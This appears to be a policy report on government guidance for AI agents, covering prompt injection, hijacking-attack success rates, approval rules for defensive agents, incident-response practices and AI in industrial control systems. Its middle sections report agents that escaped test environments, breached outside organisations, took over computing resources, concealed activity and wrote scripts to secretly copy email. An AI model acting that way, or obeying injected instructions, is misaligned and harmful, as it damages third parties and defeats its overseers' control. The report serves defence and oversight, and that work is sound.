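Human approval and narrow access matter more because the NCSC doubts that developers can stop agents from following an outsider's instructions, an attack called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, compares it with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by making the database treat whatever a user enters as data and never as a command. A language model has no such boundary. It processes its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. The NCSC therefore says that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises designers to reduce both the chance of a successful attack and the damage it can do.

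Measured success rates for attacks on AI agents vary widely with the attacker's effort. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, later that year and now called CAISSI), tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers gave the agent ordinary office tasks in a simulated environment and placed malicious instructions in the material it had to read. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest of the new attacks they developed against the model succeeded in 81%. The agent was the same in both tests, so the lower figure mainly reflected the weakness of the earlier attacks.

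Repetition also helps attackers. When the institute tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Most measurements of an agent's resistance count only single attempts, even though an attacker who can email an agent can usually do so 25 times.

Newer models have resisted attacks better. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of strong attacks compiled by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time. The success rate rose to about a third with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Anthropic was reporting on its own product. It has since released several newer models, so rates for today's agents may be lower. Still, a 5% failure rate is high for a security control, and a company whose agent reads hundreds of outside messages a day could not rely on the model to resist attacks.

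The agencies' advice takes such failures into account, and the NCSC warns operators not to depend on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Least privilege does not require the model to recognise an attack. If an attacker injects an instruction to copy the payroll, the help-desk agent cannot carry it out because it has no access to the payroll.

Human approval helps less than this comparison might suggest, because a compromised agent may send the reviewer an ordinary-looking request with an explanation that the attacker wrote. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary has little information for judging the request. Approval is a stronger safeguard when the reviewer also sees the exact action and where the instruction came from. The agencies come close to recommending this, since they want agents to record which tools they used and what information they retrieved.

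### When waiting helps the intruder

Cyber defence puts the most pressure on approval rules, because an intruder keeps working while the defender waits for approval. On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, sets of agents that automate stages of a cyberattack. Several of these frameworks began as legitimate tools for testing an organisation's defences.

 Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes how criminals adopted them to run automated attacks at low cost.

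CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA gave no total, as MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* points out. The attackers' methods and the weaknesses they exploit are familiar, but they work faster and reach more targets.

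MeriTalk reports that the security company Elastic found attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Elastic sells defensive software, so it has an interest in stressing speed. But if the figure is about right, even the six-minute review in the invented example would often be too slow. A request to block an account would wait 12 minutes if two others were ahead of it in the queue. Larger decisions take longer. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), says an alert can arrive within seconds while the decision to take a live system offline can take an hour.

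That hour may be worthwhile, because taking the wrong system offline can do as much harm as the intruder would have done, and an attacker who learned how a defensive agent reacts might provoke it into a shutdown. A defender therefore has to weigh the harm from delay against the harm from a mistaken response.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and would limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". The approval requirement is broader than the one in the joint guidance, which covers only high-impact actions. Almost every defensive measure changes the state of a system, including blocking a single internet address. On its own, the requirement would therefore let a defensive agent do little without approval except analyse and advise.

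The second phrase allows people to approve some actions in advance. For example, a security team can decide that the agent may disconnect an employee's laptop if the laptop shows specified signs of infection. A person still makes the decision, but before an attack instead of during one. Disconnecting a laptop affects one employee and is easy to undo. Shutting down the company's payment system is also easy to undo, but it affects far more people, so it would still need approval at the time.

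ASD applies this approach to response and recovery. AI may run several response playbooks (prepared sequences of defensive steps) in parallel and at machine speed. People keep oversight of high-impact decisions, and ASD calls this oversight "especially critical in AI-driven attack scenarios". In uncertain cases, the AI proposes a response for a person to review. It may also start automated recovery, but destructive or irreversible changes, such as rolling back data, need human approval.

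ASD therefore keeps the approval rule for high-impact actions, even though it accepts that defenders need to move faster. It is less strict about access. In one of its scenarios, an organisation's red team, the staff who test its defences by imitating attackers, gives a model "relatively broad permissions" to analyse the whole network. The joint guidance advises against ever giving an agent broad access. The scenario doesn't mention the model changing anything, which may be why ASD accepts it. But even read-only access carries risk, because a map of every route into a network would be valuable to an attacker.

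ASD had kept to the same position in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reports that ASD called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders but still recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. ASD also recommended increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures matured.

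CISA's November alert does not relax the need for human approval either, in this case because it contains no advice on how much autonomy to give defensive agents. It tells organisations to "designate authorized users to perform preapproved and tested containment actions", and these users appear from context to be people. Approving the actions in advance removes the wait for a manager's permission, but someone still has to be available to carry them out. CISA also urges least privilege for accounts and automated processes, which is consistent with the joint guidance it helped write in May.

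Small organisations may struggle to provide that person. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos on the employee of a small water utility who gets an alert at two in the morning and has to work out what they can disconnect without cutting off the water. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, another security company, says the practical lesson of the FBI's Countershift programme is to decide in advance who has the authority to act. He and Thomas both want the federal government to help pay for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security goes further and calls for government funding of defensive automation and standards for automated containment. All three work for companies that could benefit from such spending.

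Britain's planned Cyber Shield will test how far a government is willing to let AI agents act without human approval. Its defensive agents would detect and contain breaches at machine speed, according to Futurescot. CPO Magazine reports that they would remain under the "control and authority" of their owners in government and elsewhere. Owners could exercise that authority by approving each action or by setting limits once and letting the agents work within them, but only the second approach would let the agents contain a breach at machine speed.

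Defenders can also gain time by slowing the attacker down. In its advice of 24 November, the NCSC expected AI and agentic defence to become the best answer eventually, but warned that such programmes will take time to mature. For now it recommends limiting how many requests an account can make and placing decoy credentials where no legitimate user would look. Decoys give early warning and use up the attacking agent's time, which gives a person longer to decide. Roth would remove unneeded services and features so that an attacker has less to reach. None of these measures requires an organisation to give a defensive agent more freedom.

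## What agencies ask for when an agent acts outside its task

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests without being told to. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which lists ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such events.

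### The incidents behind the guidance

OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on 16 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), so it knew about the attack before OpenAI did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

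Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that Google and Meta models also escaped from test environments. The article cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies and an NPR report that Meta's AI breached one outside firm.

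Some of those affected waited months to be told about the incidents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, puts the delay at 84 days for an incident involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The delay was 72 days in a case involving a tip to the Philadelphia police, and about four months in Google's case.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) responded faster when its own tests went wrong. It noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. One agent had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but the human maintainer refused it. AISI told the code-hosting site GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August. According to Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three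 Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*, GitHub suspended the agent's account and worked with AISI to notify affected users.

It is hard to tell how common such events are. AISI found unauthorised activity in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. One laboratory found six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. Neither figure measures how often products on sale fail, and both count only incidents that somebody noticed. Johnson reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

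Mondaq points out that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents all happened in tests, not in ordinary commercial use. But on 9 October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by its models, several during regular use. In one case, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

### What counts as a control incident

The agencies call such an event an "SI control incident". According to National Law Review, the term covers significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that compromise a policy, control or security measure. The operator must have imposed that limit to define the task or ensure human oversight, but it can be implicit. For example, a company that asks an agent to solve a puzzle in a test environment does not need to have told it in writing not to break into another company.

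A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An event that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November seems to fit this definition. Hindustan Times reports that one of OpenAI's agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

A control incident differs from an ordinary cyber security incident because the AI system is the source of the problem rather than a target, and there may be no computer intrusion at all. The agencies' examples include moving physical equipment without authorisation, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments. By contrast, the definition CISA used in an early exercise on AI incidents, quoted by SecurityWeek, covered threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and the systems and data connected to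 it. One event can be both kinds of incident. On these definitions, the July break-in was a control incident at OpenAI and a cyber security incident at Hugging Face.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. The definition excludes an agent that obeys a prompt injection, because an attacker instructed it. It also excludes a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone planted and can trigger later.

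This exclusion separates problems that need different fixes. After a prompt injection, the operator looks for the outsider responsible and closes the route the text came in through. An uninstructed action involves no outsider, and its cause may lie in how the developer trained the model. If so, other agents built on the same model may do the same thing.

At the start of an incident, an investigator may not know which kind of problem they have. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article on the website BleepingComputer that raises this objection. The identity-security company BeyondTrust sponsored the article, and one of its employees wrote it. The article argues that investigators usually don't know an agent's intention at that point, but do have a record of its identity, permissions and actions. BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in making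 identity the starting point, but the objection is fair, and OpenAI itself was unsure why its agent had written the email scripts. The uncertainty may matter little in the first hour, since either kind of incident calls for stopping the agent and revoking its credentials, but the classification becomes important when the operator decides what to repair and what to report.

### Three invented cases

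Suppose a company is testing an agent that compares suppliers' offers. A supplier hides an instruction in its price list, and the agent follows it and emails the company's budget to the supplier. This is an ordinary cyber security incident rather than a control incident, because an adversary gave the instruction. The company would handle it under its existing procedures.

In another test, nobody hides anything, but one supplier shows its prices only to registered customers. The agent gets past the login page and copies the prices. This is a control incident because the agent exceeded its task and bypassed the supplier's security without the company asking it to. It is also a cyber security incident for the supplier, even if the prices were of little value.

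In the last case, the company gives the agent a payment account for approved orders. A manager asks it only to compare laptop offers, but it buys 200 laptops. The agent used a valid login and didn't bypass any barriers, so intrusion detection software might not detect anything unusual. The purchase is still a control incident because it exceeded the task. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* likewise distinguishes permission to use a tool from authority for every use of it.

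Small changes make this case harder to classify. If the bank had rejected the payment, the event would probably be a near-miss. If the agent had bought a single cable, the company might not consider the action significant, and the definition gives no threshold. If the manager had asked the agent to "sort out the laptops", she would arguably have instructed the purchase, and the company would have to work out which limits it had implicitly set.

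### Preparation and detection

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA's emphasis on unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". Companies that deploy agents can use the practices too. The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

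As in May, the agencies ask operators to prepare by applying least privilege. They also recommend running agents on infrastructure that is discarded after one use and allowing network connections only to approved destinations. Operators should design these controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Before the work begins, they therefore need a way to quickly block or end an agent's activity. The agencies are particularly concerned about agents copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a copy could run where nobody is monitoring it.

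The agencies also want organisations to score incidents by severity, hold drills and give outsiders a way to report problems. Before each training run, test or deployment, staff should assess the risks, and work should start only if senior leaders find them acceptable. One assessment can cover several runs, which saves time but could miss a risk that arises when someone changes the agent's tools between runs.

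Independent auditors should also check the controls. According to Johnson, critics argue that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face case and found that agents had coordinated with one another and that some had tried to conceal their activity. The investigation required knowledge of how language models behave, which a conventional security firm might lack.

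To detect actions outside an agent's task, the agencies ask each operator to define what the agent may do and to monitor both the model and the systems around it. The agent must not be able to interfere with the monitoring or the logs. The agencies also want people, not only AI systems, to test the monitors. They accept AI testing of controls only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI to monitor the models they test because there is so much data.

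### Who may stop an agent

The agencies want operators to write shutdown policies in advance. The Vanguard USA lists three triggers: unintended activity, a failure of the controls, and monitors that go down or show signs of tampering. Under the third, an operator would stop an agent it could no longer observe, even without evidence that the agent had done anything wrong.

According to National Law Review, the affected runs should shut down automatically, and the operator should pause similar agents and check them for the same fault. The shutdown doesn't need a person's prior approval, unlike high-impact actions under the May guidance, and people decide afterward whether work can resume. Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

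This arrangement suits a laboratory, where a mistaken shutdown wastes computing time but a mistaken restart could harm another organisation. It is less suitable for an agent that helps run a hospital, because stopping the agent abruptly could endanger patients. Japan AISI, the counterpart of the British institute, warns that organisations that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may suspend whole systems unnecessarily.

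A shutdown must also stop everything the agent has started. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the withdrawal, but a second agent keeps issuing changes through another service. Participants in a May NIST workshop on AI incidents raised a similar problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Isolating one computer may not be enough when an agent can act through several connected services, so the operator also has to revoke the agent's credentials. Lebanon24 notes that only the account holder can revoke some credentials, through the service that issued them, and the account holder may not know about the leak.

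Even an instant shutdown depends on a person or program noticing the problem. AISI ended its runs within an hour of spotting the data transfers. OpenAI spotted suspicious activity six days after the Hugging Face break-in ended, too late for a shutdown to stop it.

After stopping the agent, the operator preserves evidence, including model weights, logs and the actions its controls rejected. The May guidance warned that running the task again may not reproduce the error, so investigators may need all of this. MeriTalk reports that participants in the May workshop saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive data in them. People should verify the main facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them.

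### What must be true before restart

Before an agent resumes work, the agencies want the operator to have done the following:

- rebuilt the system from versions of the model, software and settings that it has verified;
- fixed or reported the vulnerabilities that the agent exploited;
- confirmed that monitoring, logging, network limits, permission limits and shutdown all work;
- checked that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident;
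- recorded the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

Senior leaders must also be satisfied with that risk, just as they must before a first run.

An operator can carry out the fourth check by replaying the agent's recorded actions against the new controls. This is a useful minimum, because a control that misses a known sequence of actions has failed. But passing this test is evidence only about that sequence, and an agent that finds one route blocked may try another. The agencies ask leaders to record how much risk they have accepted. They do not ask for proof that no further incident can happen, which no developer could give.

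Incidents during training need extra care because the model changes in response to what the developer rewards and penalises. If the developer penalises rule-breaking only when a monitor detects it, the model may learn to avoid detection instead of following the rules. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning repairs that neither reinforce the behaviour behind the incident nor make later misconduct harder to detect. Developers may not know in advance which repairs meet that standard. OpenAI suspected that training meant to help its models resist prompt injections might have caused the behaviour behind the email scripts.

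### Which reports are voluntary

The practices cover reports to four groups of recipients.

| Recipient | What the operator shares | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations whose systems the agent compromised or exploited | Notice of the incident, a timeline and transcripts | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| CISA and law enforcement | Cyber security incident reports | Mandatory where a law applies |
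| CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Details of control incidents and near-misses | Voluntary |
| The public | Details as early as feasible, where appropriate | Voluntary, unless a law requires it |

The agencies want operators' voluntary reports to the government to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it compromised. A conventional report on the Hugging Face case might list the affected servers and the stolen data. Another laboratory would learn more from an account of why the agents acted outside their task.

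Legal duties to report may be narrow. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to require reports of serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but only from covered organisations in critical infrastructure sectors. The duty begins when CISA's final rule takes effect. In March 2026, CISA was still gathering comments on how to narrow the rule, according to Mondaq's *CISA Announces New CIRCIA Town Halls Focused On "Scope And Burden"*. Because the law concerns cyber incidents, it might not apply to an agent that made an unauthorised payment with a valid login.

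A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The Medicare delay was 28 times as long, which shows how far current practice is from what some legislators want. However, the bill covers different companies and a different recipient of the reports.

### The organisations on the receiving end

Parnes, the co-founder of a security company, objects that NIST wrote its document for the laboratories and left their victims exposed. Most of the practices do concern the organisation that runs the agent. An outside organisation cannot set the agent's permissions, shut it down or preserve its logs, and it may not know that the intruder was an agent.

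The rules on notifying affected parties partly address this objection. The agencies want operators to inform everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target, such as a small company whose server it used only to reach a larger one. They also want operators to give the victim's incident responders a timeline and transcripts, which could help them establish what the agent read or changed. AISI's cooperation with GitHub shows that notification can work in practice.

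But the rule, as National Law Review describes it, doesn't set a number of days. It also depends on the operator discovering the incident and identifying who was affected, which in OpenAI's case happened only after the victim had gone public. Because the practices are voluntary, a victim can't use them to demand the transcripts. The victim may have a claim under a contract or another law, and courts may eventually treat the practices as a standard of reasonable care.

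In the agencies' defence, a victim of an agent's break-in can already use general guidance on cyber security incidents, much of which applies whether the intruder was a person or a program. There is less guidance for harm that doesn't involve a break-in. Parnes's company would also gain if more organisations bought protection against intruders. Neither point excuses an 84-day delay, during which the affected organisation may not know that it needs to investigate.

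Outside investigators could also help victims. In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks. The board would have no power to regulate, but it could produce its own account of an incident, separate from the responsible company's.

### NIST's plan for its general guidance

The October practices build on Special Publication 800-61, NIST's general guidance for responding to cyber security incidents. Its third revision, from April 2025, is meant to help organisations make incident response part of their wider management of cyber risk (NIST, 2025). NIST now plans to adapt this guidance for AI, as a step towards carrying out the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan's call for preparation so that AI failures do as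 little damage as possible to critical services.

NIST set out its intentions in Internal Report 8621, which summarises the May workshop of more than 400 participants. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cyber security incidents involving AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, notes that an attack on an AI system already fits the existing approach. Part B would be the larger change. It could cover the agent that bought 200 laptops with a valid login, and could address companies that use agents every day as well as the laboratories that test them.

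The same report foresees guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, training data and suppliers. NIST may also update its publications on log management and sharing threat information. Workshop participants wanted contracts to state who must notify whom and what evidence a supplier must hand over, because a company that buys an agent may depend on the model's developer for the records it needs. A standing community of experts from government, industry and academia would compare experiences and hold exercises.

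Participants also warned that attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. The report concludes that response procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, and calls updating them a priority. But it sets no deadlines, and the last revision of Special Publication 800-61 came more than twelve years after the previous one.

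## Industrial control systems: keeping language models out of safety decisions

A water plant has to keep treating water while staff investigate a faulty AI agent, and a mistake there can make people ill. On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises on using AI in such places. The Five Eyes agencies wrote it with the FBI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, and they refer readers to it in their May 2026 guidance on agents.

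The agencies wrote the principles for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The advice covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents in operational technology (OT).

### How a plant differs from an office

Operational technology (OT) opens valves, runs pumps and releases water from dams, so its failures can injure people, while office software failures usually lose time or data. CISA and its partners therefore use "safety" only for protection from physical harm and "security" for the protection of information and computer systems. A plant that is secure against intruders can still be unsafe if a model misreads a sensor.

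Many plants also run day and night, and a pumping station that supplies a town cannot simply stop after hours for a restart, as an office server can. A false alarm may cause a needless shutdown, and repeated false alarms distract operators from real ones.

Much industrial control equipment is old and lacks the computing power or standard data formats that AI tools need. Connecting it to a supplier's cloud service can open a new route for attackers.

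The systems that keep a plant safe must behave predictably. Conventional controllers follow fixed rules, such as closing a valve when the pressure reaches a set limit, so engineers can work out in advance what a controller will do. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same input can produce different answers. An answer may also arrive too late for a process with strict timing requirements.

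### The four principles

The agencies' first principle is to understand AI, including how it fails. A model can drift, or become less accurate, when a plant changes its process and the new sensor readings no longer resemble the training data. Staff may also lose the skills to run equipment by hand. The agencies want operators to train staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

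Under the second principle, an operator considers whether AI suits the task and whether an established technology would do it as well. In the agencies' fictional example, a company wants a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, it sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, with few false alarms. These targets give the company a reason to reject a model that predicts failures accurately but saves little.

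The third principle covers governance and assurance, meaning clear responsibilities, audits and tests. Operators should test a system on equipment built for testing, then on realistic equipment outside the live plant, and only then in production. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly concern office IT and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that plants require. Operators may therefore have to gather much of the safety evidence themselves.

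The fourth principle is to build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms, so that an AI failure does not disrupt critical operations. Operators should list every AI component and everything that depends on it, log inputs and outputs, and define the limits of safe behaviour.

### Which AI belongs at which layer

The agencies use the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing an industrial site into layers according to their distance from the physical process.

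| Layer | What it contains | AI uses in the principles |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators, such as valves | Source of training data, mainly for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Devices that regulate one process or line automatically | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or help maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Screens and software for watching and controlling a process | Predictive models that warn of equipment problems |
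| 3: site-wide supervision | Historical data and support for the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models, agents and analysis of plant data |

According to CISA and its partners, predictive models typically work at layers 0 to 3, while language models typically work at layers 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice rather than setting a rule, but it fits the rest of their advice. A language model on the business network can't directly move a valve, so someone has to read its output and act on it.

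The arrangement works only if the layers stay separate. The agencies prefer the plant to send data out, ideally through a one-way link, without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in. A recent intrusion shows the danger of such connections. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that an attacker used Claude and GPT models inside the business network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico. Claude identified a gateway to the plant as a potentially critical target and looked for a way through. The attempt failed, and the security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker compromised operational systems.

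### Is the line on language models a prohibition?

In their main statement on language models, the agencies conclude that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for ...". The statement appears under "Reliability" in a table of risks, after warnings that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can fabricate plausible but false information.

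This is strong advice, not a prohibition. The words "almost certainly" leave room for exceptions, although the agencies name none. They also state in a disclaimer that the document does not "impose requirements" and that any action taken under it is voluntary. Existing legal duties still apply, so an operator that let a language model decide when to shut down a boiler might break other rules, such as those that nuclear regulators enforce.

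The wording is unclear about which AI it covers. "AI such as LLMs" could include predictive models, but the layer table lists small predictive models that help a controller maintain a safe state, which is close to a safety function. The warning about fabricated information applies best to language models. The agencies probably mean to keep language models and similar systems out of safety decisions and to let operators judge narrow predictive models case by case.

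CISA and its partners also do not define a safety decision. Stopping a chlorine leak clearly involves one and choosing which of two identical pumps to run usually does not, but many decisions fall in between, including small changes to a chemical dose.

Requiring a person to make the final decision does not remove the risk either. The same table lists false information given to decision makers as a possible cause of unsafe conditions or damaged equipment. As with any approval, the person deciding needs evidence beyond the model's output, such as a reading from another sensor.

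### Responsibility, fallback and suppliers

The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They want the plant's owner, the AI developer, the equipment supplier and any contractor to agree on their roles beforehand, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an accident.

How closely people must supervise AI depends on what it can do. If a model only makes recommendations, staff can review them through the plant's normal process for approving changes. The agencies urge more caution with AI that directly influences control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They advise operators to limit how much AI can actively control without a human in the loop. A safety threshold or a reading from another sensor should trigger human intervention if AI updates the control logic.

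Any process that uses AI needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must become before the plant switches over, and include the switchover in safety procedures and incident plans.

Manual operation may be hard to sustain. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) describes an industry coalition's report, which cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Conventional automation is therefore a more realistic fallback for many plants, but only if companies keep the old control software installed and maintained, rather than removing it to save money, and staff still know how to use it.

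An operator may also acquire AI without choosing to, because some industrial devices now come with it built in. The agencies advise buyers to require suppliers to disclose AI features and list software components. Contracts should also cover where the models run, how the supplier uses plant data and when the operator can switch the AI off. Suppliers should tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This duty is broader than ordinary reporting of security flaws, since a model can give dangerous advice even when nobody has attacked it. A small utility may struggle to get a large supplier to accept these terms, and the principles do not oblige the supplier to do so.

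### Three uses at a water plant

Suppose a town's water plant is considering using AI to predict pump failures, draft maintenance reports and change the chlorine dose. The plant and its figures are invented.

The pump model passes most easily. It is a predictive model at layer 3 that reads vibration and temperature data and recommends repairs. The plant can send it copies of the data without giving it any control over the pumps. If the model is wrong, staff may replace a good pump or miss a failing one, so the plant keeps its normal inspections and a spare pump.

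False alarms are the main practical difficulty. Suppose the model checks 20 pumps every day and four pumps fail in a year. The model catches all four, with one alarm each, but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the remaining 7,296 checks. Staff receive about 77 alarms a year, of which 73 are false. This is why CISA and its partners ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of true ones. The plant might require a second abnormal reading before it sends out a technician.

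The language model that drafts maintenance reports also passes, but on different conditions. It works on the business network with exported records, and a technician checks each draft against the original readings before filing it. The plant also keeps network diagrams and other sensitive data out of any service run by an outside company. An error in a draft could still affect safety. If the model wrote that someone had tested an emergency valve when nobody had, an engineer might postpone a necessary test. The plant should never accept a draft as proof that work was done.

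An agent that changes the chlorine dose at a water treatment plant on its own is not acceptable. Too little chlorine can leave germs in the water, and too much can harm people who drink it. If the plant treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour and an operator checks the dose every half hour, up to 500 cubic metres could get the wrong dose before anyone noticed. An attacker might also feed the agent false data or a hidden instruction.

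The plant could instead let the agent propose a dose. An operator would compare the proposal with an independent chlorine sensor and enter any change through the existing control system. A conventional controller would reject doses outside limits set by engineers and keep dosing safely if the agent failed. This arrangement would be compatible with the principles.

A harder version would let the agent adjust the dose by itself within a narrow range that engineers had found safe. The plant's operators could argue that the engineers and the conventional controller made the safety decision, and that the agent was only saving chemicals. This argument has some force, because the agencies advise operators to limit such control rather than rule it out. But the agencies also ask whether an established technology would do the job. A conventional controller can already adjust chlorine according to water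 flow and sensor readings, and its behaviour is much easier to predict. The operators would need evidence that the agent did better before accepting the extra risk.

### What the authorities added in 2026

In April 2026, NIST began work on a set of voluntary AI practices for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists the sector's needs, including predictable behaviour and systems that fail safely. The note is more open to autonomy than the December principles. Its examples include autonomous robots with conventional fail-safe controllers, and agents that respond to cyber incidents within tested limits. NIST also wants operators to have more confidence "to deploy AI agents and tools". The note is a plan and a call for contributions, so it does not yet contain a test that a water plant could apply.

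The US Energy Department has concentrated on testing. Its *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced Mjölnir, a testbed where utilities can upload their AI models and run simulated attacks on them. The tests measure how likely a model is to behave unsafely or reveal sensitive data.

In July the department extended the system to language models and agents. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the extension, Stormbreaker, which offers two kinds of test. In one, the tester changes a single component, such as the instructions or a tool, and measures the effect. In the other, the scenario gets harder until the model fails. The dosing agent, for example, might cope with one faulty sensor but fail with two. The department offers Stormbreaker as a service to utilities and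 sets no pass mark for using an agent in a control room.

Water authorities have focused more on security. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned water systems about public records requests from companies selling AI services. One company had asked for "all SCADA logs for 2026" covering treatment, distribution and wastewater. Operators use SCADA software to monitor and control a plant, and its logs can reveal how the plant works. The warning is consistent with the December advice to protect operating data, but does not address whether an agent may control a plant.

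The NSA issued its own operational technology (OT) guidance in October, mainly for national security systems, military networks and defence companies. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the guidance recommends continuously verifying users, devices and communications, assuming that an attacker may already be inside the network. An agent approved last month would therefore have to prove its identity again today, though this would not prevent it from choosing the wrong dose. The NSA also warned that integrating AI into OT creates new risks and opportunities for disruption.

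### Agents in and around control rooms

The most detailed account of a working deployment comes from California's grid operator, CAISO, which also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro) describes agents that review planned outages, in which a power plant or transmission line shuts down for work. CAISO receives more than 500 new requests a day for generators and 200 for transmission lines. Reviewing them takes staff about 40 hours in total.

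One agent analyses the next day's requests each night and flags anomalies, covering more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. Another answers questions about procedures and cites the source, and a third monitors critical outages for new problems. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision.

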